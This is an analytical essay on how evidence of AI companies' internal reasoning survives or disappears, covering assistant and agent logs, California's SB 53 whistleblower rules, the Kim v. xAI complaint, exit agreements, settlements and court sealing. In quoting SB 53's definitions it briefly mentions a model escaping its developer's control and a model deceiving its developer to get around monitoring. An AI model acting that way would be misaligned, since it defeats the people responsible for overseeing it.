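Call transcripts most directly undermine the old advice to phone instead of writing. If software records every call by default, an executive has to switch it off to keep a conversation private, and colleagues may notice. But a company can keep a summary and delete the full transcript. A summary that reads "the team aligned on the 14th" would leave out a manager's objection, and a mistaken one could attribute an opinion to somebody who never held it.

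Requests to an AI assistant could be surprisingly candid. An executive who wants help with a board memo has a reason to explain the real situation, because the draft will be worse if she doesn't. She may also tell the assistant what to leave out, which would put her private and public reasons in the same document. However, people also ask assistants to argue for things they don't believe. If she asks for "the best case for launching now", she may have made up her mind, or she may want to see how strong the other side's argument is.

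Whether an AI assistant's logs survive depends largely on who holds them. If staff use an outside company's assistant, that company may keep a copy that their employer can't delete. An AI company whose staff use its own models holds both the user's and the provider's records, and decides how long to keep them. Its litigation hold might preserve email and chat but let the assistant's logs expire on their usual schedule, the kind of gap Duane Morris describes.

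A company may also claim that some of these requests are privileged. An AI assistant is not a lawyer, so an executive who asks it on her own whether an early launch would breach a contract has a weaker claim than an executive who emails the legal department or a lawyer who uses the assistant to prepare for trial. Cases in between are likely to be harder, such as when an executive pastes her lawyer's advice into an assistant and asks for a shorter version. It could matter then whether the assistant's provider can read the text, since privilege depends on confidentiality.

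The agent's log is the most reliable of these records for timing and the least informative about motive. It would probably show who stopped the tests and when, in far more detail than anyone could remember years later. If the company said it launched because the model had passed all 80 tests, a log ending at test 60 would disprove that. But the log wouldn't show whether an executive stopped the tests out of fear of a rival or because they sincerely thought the last 20 were redundant.

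Machine logs will therefore mostly preserve how a company carried out its decisions. They will preserve an executive's reasons only when somebody typed them into a tool or said them while a tool was recording, and an executive who knows about the record can leave them out. An agent can follow the instruction "Stop the run" without being given a reason, whereas a human tester would probably ask why.

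## Whether whistleblower laws will bring out internal reasoning

A tester who asks why a model is launching before her tests are finished may get an honest answer that nobody writes down. She could report that answer the next day, long before a lawsuit could reveal it. Whether she does will depend partly on whether the law protects her job and whom it lets her tell.

The law most likely to protect her is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of it concerns safety documents that AI companies must publish or send to the state, but it also added whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code, as sections 1107 to 1107.2. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

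### What SB 53 protects

The rules apply to every "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency and safety duties. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows one of these, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

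A risk has to meet all of these conditions to count as catastrophic:

- It is foreseeable and material.
- A single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.
- The model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or would escape the control of its developer or user, or would act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
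- No exception applies. The exceptions are for information already public in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute.

A model that might kill exactly 50 people in one accident falls just outside SB 53's definition. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of the act, adds that the definition excludes a cyberattack that a human directs, however large. Hundreds of deaths might also fall outside it if they happened in separate incidents.

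A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include an actual catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) that leads to injury or property loss. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only part of the safety team. Courts may have to decide which reading applies.

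The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The company may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these protected reports.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the employee who reported monthly updates on their investigation and response. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as a developer of this size from public information, though there are probably more by now.

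This channel could add to the historical record even if no report leaves the company. Managers who reject a warning in conversation would have to account for their response, and the directors would see that account. A later plaintiff could demand those exchanges in discovery. However, SB 53 sets no period for keeping them, and an update could be as uninformative as "we reviewed the matter and took appropriate steps".

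Employees may also not notice that the channel has a lower standard than the ban on retaliation. They may submit a report in good faith, but the ban protects them only if they have reasonable cause. The tester who suspects from two odd transcripts that a model is hiding an ability could use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if her manager worked out who she was and fired her. LawAI notes that it may not be hard to identify who made a report when a safety team has only a few people.

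If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask for a quick temporary order, which stays in force during an appeal, and for legal fees if she wins. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, written for employers, says she can also seek damages. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds the law's text unclear on damages and expects litigation.

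The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in that much in about eleven minutes, so most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of a lawsuit.

### What changed before the bill passed

Earlier drafts protected far more people. Any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between September 2 and September 5, 2025, replaced "employee" with "covered employee" and removed contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing six days later, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

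Some amendments widened the protection. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the ban on retaliation first applied only to "large" developers and now applies to all frontier developers. The anonymous channel originally took reports of danger and of false statements about catastrophic risk, and now takes reports of any violation of the act's transparency and safety duties.

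It is hard to find out who asked for the narrower wording. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from companies and campaigners but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

The best available account comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, who spoke to the newspaper. AI companies had argued that insiders might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi accepted that if too many people were protected, more of them would use the protection unfairly. He wanted to protect the public without letting whistleblowers drag companies through disputes "in public or in private".

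SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, and state law exempts the reports to officials from public records requests, so a contractor who reported to the Attorney General would not be publishing anything. The companies' concern about trade secrets is reasonable, and it would justify limits on what a contractor may disclose and to whom, which the bill already had. It is a much weaker reason to exclude contractors, especially as LawAI says that frontier companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

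As enacted, SB 53 lets a covered employee report danger from a foreseeable risk, or any violation of the act, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Critics overstate their case on this point. The San Francisco Public Press reports that, apart from predicted mass catastrophes, the law protects only employees whose concerns have already led to injury or death, and its comparison with other industries marks SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. Most of the act's "critical safety incidents" do require harm, but that list determines which jobs make someone a covered employee and doesn't limit what they may report.

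Their complaint about uncertainty is much stronger. Before reporting, an employee has to decide whether she has reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties, though nobody in the field can estimate such numbers well. According to the newspaper's comparison, federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. New York protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which LawAI says can include significant harm to a single person.

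### Five people with something to report

SB 53 leaves in place an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A large developer breaks the law under SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. Employees who are not "covered" keep their right to report such violations, according to the codified text at FindLaw.

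The two laws together produce quite different results for five invented people at a large developer.

| Person | What they can show | Protected by SB 53's own rules? | Protected by section 1102.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator | The company skipped a test its framework requires | Yes | Yes |
| Product engineer | The same | No, unless their job involves safety incidents | Yes |
| Contractor | The same | No | No, unless a court treats them as an employee |
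| Risk evaluator | A catastrophic risk, but no violation | Yes | No |
| Strategist | A memo urging an early release to beat a rival | No | No |

A product engineer has more protection than some critics imply, because the law protects any employee who tells the state that their company has violated its framework. LawAI thinks an engineer who reported a violation through the internal channel would also be protected, but it is unclear whether the company has to let them use that channel. Neither law would protect an engineer who reported a catastrophic risk that broke no rule.

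A contractor may have the same document as an employed engineer and could lose their contract for reporting it. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are an employee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns employers that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly responsible for the same worker. But the contractor would have to risk reporting before knowing whether a court would agree.

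SB 53 did the most for evaluators who see danger but no legal violation. Before 2026, California law did not protect their reports. They can now go to the Attorney General, although LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law.

The strategist's memo might read, "Our main rival launches in March. If we're second, we lose the big corporate customers, so we should go in February." Historians would learn more about the company's motives from this than from a list of skipped tests. But wanting to beat a competitor is legal, and the memo does not mention any danger. If the strategist sent it to an official, the company could fire them without breaking either law.

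Whistleblower law therefore protects people who disclose evidence of motive only when they do so as part of reporting a danger or a violation. An evaluator who reports a skipped test can include an executive's message explaining why the lab skipped it. But skipping the test would be a violation whatever the reason, so she might leave the message out, and an official who received it might not need it.

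The company's public statements could change the strategist's position. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An investigator judging good faith has to ask what the people behind the statement believed. Suppose the company announced that it chose the launch date only after completing its risk assessment, but the memo shows that executives had fixed the date a month earlier. The strategist could then reasonably believe that the memo revealed a violation and report it.

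What employees can report also depends on the wording of the safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model. If the company promises that a named committee will read every test result and record its reasons, skipping that step is a violation that any employee can report. If it promises only that leadership will "consider relevant information", employees have much less to report, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

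### Where a report goes

An employee can contact the Attorney General through an existing state hotline. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the office refers calls to the appropriate agency, and officials must keep the caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not adding its own guarantee of confidentiality, an omission that matters once that review ends.

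The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The public cannot get these reports through a records request, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act. Legislators justified the exemption by saying the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety.

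The public should instead get an annual summary. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of official reports, lists the first one as due on January 1, 2027. It will go to the Governor and the Legislature. The Attorney General must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or an employee's confidentiality. Readers might learn that the Attorney General's office reviewed nine reports, four of them about testing before release. They would then know that employees were using the law, but not which company had skipped a test or what its executives had said about it.

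The details could still come out later. If the Attorney General sues a company for breaking its framework, the complaint will normally be public. A legislative committee could also call the employee to a hearing, and section 1102.5 protects employees who testify about violations before a public body. Both depend on officials deciding to act, but a fired employee can file a lawsuit herself, so the public may learn most from cases in which the company retaliated.

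### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

A former xAI engineer has already filed such a lawsuit. Devin Kim joined the company in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and moved full-time to its safety team in July 2025. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, fired him on September 15, 2025. Kim sued in a California state court on June 9, 2026, and Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) sets out his account.

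The complaint contains internal reasoning of a kind that people rarely write down. Kim alleges that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and wanted to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as fast as possible. He says Ba called AI safety "useless". He also alleges that in August 2025, during the release of the Grok Code 1 model, Ba misrepresented the model to avoid testing that EU rules required, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. Kim says Musk had to intervene.

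These remarks became public much faster than the messages in the Musk trial, because a complaint is normally public as soon as a plaintiff files it. The comment about unsafe models came out about ten months after Ba allegedly made it, while the texts about OpenAI's board took more than two years.

But nobody has yet tested the complaint's allegations under oath. Kim wants damages, and shortly before he sued he became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that xAI and SpaceX, which now owns it, did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Searches found no later ruling. The complaint also presents Musk as a supporter of safety whose orders Ba ignored, which may be accurate but also suits Kim, who had asked Musk to reinstate him.

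Kim could not use SB 53, because Ba fired him two weeks before Newsom signed it and more than three months before it took effect. His main claims rest on section 1102.5 and on section 98.6, a related ban on retaliation. He also claims wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith, and alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting.

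Section 1102.5 requires him to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting violations of law, so his lawyers have to connect each safety concern to a statute. They argue that a chatbot that explains how to make bombs or bioweapons could break a federal law against distributing weapons information. For racial bias in Grok, they cite California's policy on AI and discrimination. They also claim that xAI misled consumers about how safe and fair Grok was. A judge may accept all of this, but an engineer should not have to do this much legal research before deciding whether to complain.

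SB 53 would have given Kim a simpler argument about bioweapons, at least after July 2025, when he was collecting data on catastrophic risks for the safety team. His warnings in January 2025, when he was leading a team that built research tools, might not have qualified. His report on racial bias, the project he was about to present when Ba fired him, would still have depended on other laws because the act does not count discrimination as a catastrophic risk.

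The case also shows how quickly a whistleblower can lose access to evidence. On the evening Ba fired Kim, a human resources employee took his laptop and cut off his access to xAI's systems. Kim now has to rely on his memory, on colleagues such as the company's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks, and on whatever records xAI kept. SB 53 protects employees who disclose information, but does not specify whether they may copy documents beforehand.

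If the case reaches discovery, Kim's lawyers can ask for Ba's messages about Kim and safety. But OpenAI's witness in the Texas case claims that xAI's leaders routinely used disappearing messages in the months before Kim lost his job. xAI might also claim privilege over parts of Kim's written report on bias because he sent it to the legal department, although he also sent it to Ba and other colleagues.

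A judge might never hear a similar case, because many employees sign agreements to take disputes to private arbitration. Luskin notes that SB 53 leaves such agreements in force. Eight engineers whom SpaceX fired over a letter criticising Musk had all signed one. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*, a federal appeals court let them stay in open court on November 10, 2026, but only because a 2022 law exempts disputes over sexual harassment. An evaluator fired for a report about bioweapons could not use that exemption.

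### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can also silence people who have already left. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. William Saunders, who had worked on a team studying how to control highly advanced AI, told a Senate hearing that employees who refused would lose all their equity, and that the agreement barred those who signed from telling anyone they had done so.

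Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the agreement and risked nearly $2 million in vested equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that press coverage made OpenAI back down and that the law had offered him little protection. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

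SB 53 addresses part of that complaint. A frontier developer can no longer use a contract to stop a covered employee from warning the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. If a contract took away her shares for giving such a warning, she could argue that it "prevents" the report, although the act does not mention equity. But the act does not ban non-disparagement agreements in general, so a company could still ask her to promise not to criticise it in an interview or a memoir. The act also does not mention former employees.

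Sayidali and colleagues describe a more recent dispute, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true. Even if hers is, concerns about child safety would not normally meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so to be protected she would probably need to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

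### Federal and European rules

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Luskin notes that the bill would also override arbitration agreements.

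Of the five invented people, the contractor would gain most from the bill, while the strategist would still have no protection for a memo about beating a rival. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies, but that does not guarantee a vote on this bill.

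Another federal bill could weaken California's protection. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would set national safety rules for the most capable models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the wider plan would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress replaced SB 53's duties, an engineer could no longer report a company's breach of its own framework as a violation of SB 53. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so the engineer might still be protected if the federal version made companies follow their own frameworks.

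The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects a much wider group, including contractors, shareholders, trainees and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example when there is an imminent danger or when officials have failed to act on a report. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of that act. An employee who saw someone mislead European regulators about a model, as Kim alleges Ba did, would clearly have something to report. However, the directive also deals with breaches of law, so it would not protect someone who disclosed a memo that showed only a wish to beat a rival. The directive will mainly help people who work for these companies in Europe, while executives probably make most release decisions in the United States.

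### Do such laws lead people to speak?

SB 53 is too new to study, but there is good research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than either the Securities and Exchange Commission or the companies' auditors did. Of the employees whose names were known, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

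Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. In one study, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, and the study could count only frauds that somebody eventually exposed. But *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) reached a similar conclusion using court rulings that made such rewards easier or harder to obtain. It found that stronger incentives led to more whistleblower lawsuits, and that a larger share of them ended in settlements.

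Employees are also more willing to report wrongdoing when retaliation would cost them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers made more complaints about workplace safety after states increased unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares, but by the same reasoning, researchers should be more willing to report if they wouldn't lose their shares.

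Suppose an evaluator has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the company will fire her if she reports a danger. If she would have a 50 percent chance of recovering the shares in court, reporting costs her an average of $400,000 (0.4 × 0.5 × $2 million). If SB 53's burden of proof raises her chance of recovery to 70 percent, the average cost falls to $240,000. Reporting is still very expensive, and the act offers no reward to offset the cost.

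People sometimes accept such losses out of conviction, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do. AI companies also employ many people who joined because they worry about the technology, so the fraud studies may underestimate how many would speak up. But fraud usually leaves false accounts or invoices that an employee can point to and investigators know how to use. An evaluator who thinks her company released a model too early may be able to point only to a disagreement about probabilities.

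Stronger whistleblower protection could also lead managers to keep their reasoning from staff who might report it. At Google, an employee suggested leaving a colleague out of a chat because he was under a litigation hold. Managers who know that safety staff can report to the state might likewise settle a launch date before inviting them to the meeting. A safety evaluator could then report that the tests were unfinished, but not why the company launched anyway.

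## How settlements and sealed files keep evidence from the public

Devin Kim's complaint put Jimmy Ba's alleged remarks on the public record, but xAI controls most of the messages that could confirm them, if those messages still exist. If xAI paid Kim to drop the case before his lawyers filed the messages in court, the public would probably never read them.

A settlement can keep secret both the evidence and the terms, meaning what each side pays or promises. If outsiders learned that an AI company had paid an injured user $8 million, they might guess that the company expected to lose, but it may have paid to save legal fees or to spare its chief executive a day of questioning. They would learn far more about why the company launched from the invented manager's message about beating a rival while the cyber tests were unfinished. For anyone studying a release decision, secret evidence is therefore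 a much greater loss than secret terms, unless the terms include a promise about how the company will test its next model.

### What a settlement closes

A settlement cancels the trial, at which lawyers would have shown documents to witnesses in open court. It often includes a promise by the plaintiff not to discuss the case, which prevents the plaintiff from telling a journalist or the next plaintiff which documents to ask for. Such a promise can't excuse anyone from answering a subpoena, and under SB 53 it can't stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to California's Attorney General.

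The protective order then determines what happens to the opponent's copies. The federal court in northern California offers litigants a model order that gives each side 60 days after the case ends to return or destroy the other's confidential material. Lawyers may keep an archive of court filings, transcripts, exhibits and their own work, but they must keep it confidential. They must return or destroy most of the documents they never used.

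The company still has its originals, but once the case ends it can delete them under its ordinary retention policy, unless another lawsuit or an investigation requires it to keep them. A litigation hold could preserve the manager's message long enough for the opposing lawyers to get it, and the company could still delete it within a year of the settlement.

The timing of the settlement therefore matters a great deal, as the possible fates of that message show.

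| How the dispute ends | Outsiders who have read the message | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement before anyone sues | Probably nobody | Nothing |
| Settlement during discovery | The opposing lawyers | The complaint and early motions |
| Settlement after a lawyer quotes the message in a motion | The lawyers and the judge | The quotation, unless the judge seals it |
| Trial | The lawyers, the judge and the jury | The exhibit and the testimony about it |

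### SpaceXAI's deal with Apple

The public may learn little about the terms of a settlement, as the Texas lawsuit over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone shows. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceXAI. On September 14, SpaceXAI and X told the court they had resolved their dispute with Apple and asked it to dismiss those claims for good. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI* reports that the filing did not disclose any terms or whether money had changed hands.

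OpenAI, now the only defendant, filed an emergency motion the next day to see the agreement. It argued that the terms might undermine the claims SpaceXAI was still pursuing, according to Law360. If Apple had agreed to build Grok into the iPhone, for example, SpaceXAI would have found it harder to argue that the ChatGPT deal had shut Grok out.

Judge Pittman ordered the companies to give him a copy of their settlement for private review (Atkins, 2026, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). On September 17 he refused OpenAI's request to see it. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI non vedrà l'accordo segreto tra X, SpaceXAI e Apple*, he wrote that courts hesitate to order disclosure of confidential settlements and do so only when the agreement bears on a specific issue at trial or in a request for judgment without a trial. He had read this agreement and found nothing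 of that kind. He added that keeping such deals confidential supports a federal policy of encouraging settlement (*OpenAI non potrà conoscere i dettagli dell'accordo segreto tra Apple e SpacexAI*, 2026).

Pittman's private review was a sensible compromise, because OpenAI could hardly prove that a document it had not read was relevant. But he was checking whether the terms mattered to an antitrust claim, not whether the public would benefit from knowing them.

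The ruling covered only the agreement, not the evidence about Apple's choice of ChatGPT. Before the settlement, the court had made Craig Federighi a custodian after SpaceXAI argued that he had made "high-level, strategic decisions" about the OpenAI deal, according to 9to5Mac. *'Sauce For The Goose'* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge had also ordered X to offer 20 of its employees for extra depositions.

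Apple's exit does not by itself destroy any of this evidence, because the case against OpenAI continues. OpenAI is preparing to ask for judgment without a trial, and either side may quote Apple's documents in arguing over that request. If SpaceXAI and OpenAI settled before then, most of the evidence would probably stay with the lawyers until they returned or destroyed it.

### Quotations unsealed in New York

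On the same day that Pittman kept the settlement closed, internal statements from OpenAI and Microsoft became public in the New York Times' copyright case. They appeared in a brief in which the newspaper and other publishers asked for judgment without a trial. According to Qubit's *Nyilvánosságra került, hogy egy Microsoft-vezető szerint az AI-modellek lopásra épülnek* (2026), the brief quotes admissions previously available only in sealed or redacted documents and testimony.

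The stage of the case probably helped. In *Lugosch v. Pyramid* (2006), the federal appeals court for New York held that papers supporting such a request carry a strong presumption of public access, and that the public doesn't have to wait for the judge to rule on the request before seeing them. Press accounts don't explain exactly how the redactions were removed. The companies may have dropped some objections, or the judge may have overruled them.

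Some of the material shows what people at the companies thought about training and releasing models. According to Qubit, OpenAI's staff expected in 2022 that GPT-4 would memorise a lot of data and so be surprisingly good at reproducing text. OpenAI released the model in March 2023. When Brockman learned that employees had found a "hack" to get around the Times' paywall, he replied "ah nice", according to Arab News. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said publishers faced an "existential threat" from products like his.

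The most quoted person is Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science. In a January 2023 memo, he described training on unlicensed content as perhaps the largest theft of labour in history. The memo became public three years and eight months later, almost three years after the Times sued.

Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* calls the filings the clearest public view yet of what executives were saying internally about the issues in the case. But the publishers' lawyers chose the quotations to win an argument, and quoting a document in a brief does not make the rest of it public. Microsoft says Hecht's comments reflect one employee's perspective, and in another court filing one of its managers said the company employs Hecht specifically to raise unconventional, theoretical points. If so, his memo proves that someone at Microsoft raised the objection, but outsiders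 would need his superiors' replies to learn why the company went ahead anyway. Brockman's two-word reply is better evidence of what a leader knew, because he was answering someone who had just told him.

The quotations would stay public even if a settlement cancelled the trial before the judge ruled, because newspapers have already printed them. The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* reports that a ruling is unlikely before 2027, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the request was still pending on November 2.

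A company can't keep a message filed in court secret just by settling the case. When Apple and the chip company Rivos paused a trade secrets case to negotiate, the judge still had several requests to seal or remove documents in front of him. In its *Sealing Order* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California said it had to resolve those requests "regardless of whether the case settles", and cited the public's long-standing right to inspect court records.

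### Evidence used in a second case

After a company settles one lawsuit, the same documents may become evidence in another. The publishers and authors suing OpenAI in New York have repeatedly obtained evidence from Musk v. Altman.

The plaintiffs' lawyers first asked for two memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and his deposition. At a hearing on January 15, 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand these over for the opposing lawyers' eyes only. Her written order the next day seemed to contradict that ruling by refusing the request as premature, because material from the Musk case had just become public. In a letter in News and Class Plaintiffs' *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), the lawyers pointed out that the release included only limited portions of the deposition and neither memo. They wanted the material quickly because one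 memo raised concerns about Brockman, whom they were due to question on January 29.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce portions of Brockman's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On May 21, three days after the verdict in Musk's case, she also ordered it to produce the depositions of Altman, Brockman, Nadella and the witness who had testified for OpenAI as a company.

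The judge gave two reasons for the order, both quoted in MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026). The testimony was relevant to "OpenAI's commercialization efforts", and lawyers could compare it with what the same witnesses said later in the copyright case. That comparison could help historians too. If an executive tells one court that money hardly mattered and another that it was essential, they have to explain the difference under oath.

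OpenAI then handed over the transcripts without the exhibits, arguing that the order did not cover them. When a lawyer in a transcript asks "What did you mean by this?", the exchange is not much use without the document in question. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the exhibits by 5 pm the next day or pay $100 a day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026). OpenAI could easily afford that, but openly defying a judge risks much heavier sanctions.

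These orders gave the evidence only to a second group of lawyers, though some of it may have become public since. Arab News does not say whether Nadella's sworn remark in the September brief came from the Musk case or the copyright case.

Overlapping lawsuits also make it harder for a company to buy silence, because it has to settle with everyone who holds the document. But the second plaintiff usually has to act before the first case's lawyers destroy their copies, and a protective order may restrict how those lawyers share them. *X Corp., Apple, OpenAI Hash Out Antitrust Suit Discovery* (Brewer, 2025) reports that the parties in the Texas case agreed to ask the Texas judge to resolve any dispute about using that case's discovery in a separate California suit against OpenAI.

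Journalists, researchers and campaigners can ask a judge to unseal a file even if they have no stake in the lawsuit. A law clinic at New York University did this in the radio host Mark Walters's defamation case against OpenAI in Georgia. The court had sealed part of the record in November 2024, and at a hearing the following April, neither Walters nor OpenAI opposed the clinic's request. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) opened the material because nobody had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. The records had been closed for about five months. In a contested case, a journalist may need a lawyer and face a long wait.

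### How common sealing is

Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, examined the records of 288,846 civil cases in 52 federal districts and found sealed settlement agreements in 1,270 of them, or 0.44 percent (*Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, 2004). In 97 percent of the cases with sealed agreements, the complaint was still public, so anyone could read what the plaintiff had alleged.

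This low figure is almost useless for estimating how common secret settlements are, because parties seldom file their agreements in court. They sign a private contract and ask the judge to dismiss the case. If, to use invented figures, 60 percent of the cases had settled and half of those settlements had contained a confidentiality clause, then 30 percent would have ended in a secret settlement, nearly 70 times the share the researchers could count. The agreement between SpaceXAI and Apple reached a judge only because OpenAI demanded to see it.

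The study also counted sealed agreements rather than sealed evidence. Reuters examined sealed evidence in *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), which covered 115 of the largest groups of defective-product cases in federal courts over about 20 years. The groups contained nearly 250,000 individual lawsuits over deaths and injuries. Reuters found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of the 115 groups. In 85 percent of the cases where it found such secrecy, the judges gave no explanation.

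Those were huge cases about drugs, medical devices and other products, so the share may be lower in ordinary lawsuits. Reporters also can't read a sealed document to check whether it contained a trade secret. But they could count only the evidence that lawyers had filed, which leaves out everything that the companies produced in discovery but nobody used. The missing explanations are the most worrying result, because an outsider can't easily challenge a judge's reasons without knowing them. The missing explanations also fit Engstrom's finding that trial courts apply a laxer standard than the one they announce.

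A lawsuit over an injury from an AI model would be more like the cases Reuters studied than like the average case in the Federal Judicial Center's sample. If many users sued over the same model, a judge might seal the company's test results just as readily.

### What secrecy buys

Companies sometimes hand over more evidence because a court can keep it secret. The protective order helped persuade Wang to make OpenAI produce the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the conversations contained private and even privileged information from people with "no role or stake in this case". If Wang couldn't have kept the conversations confidential, that objection would have been much stronger, and she might have ordered OpenAI to produce far less.

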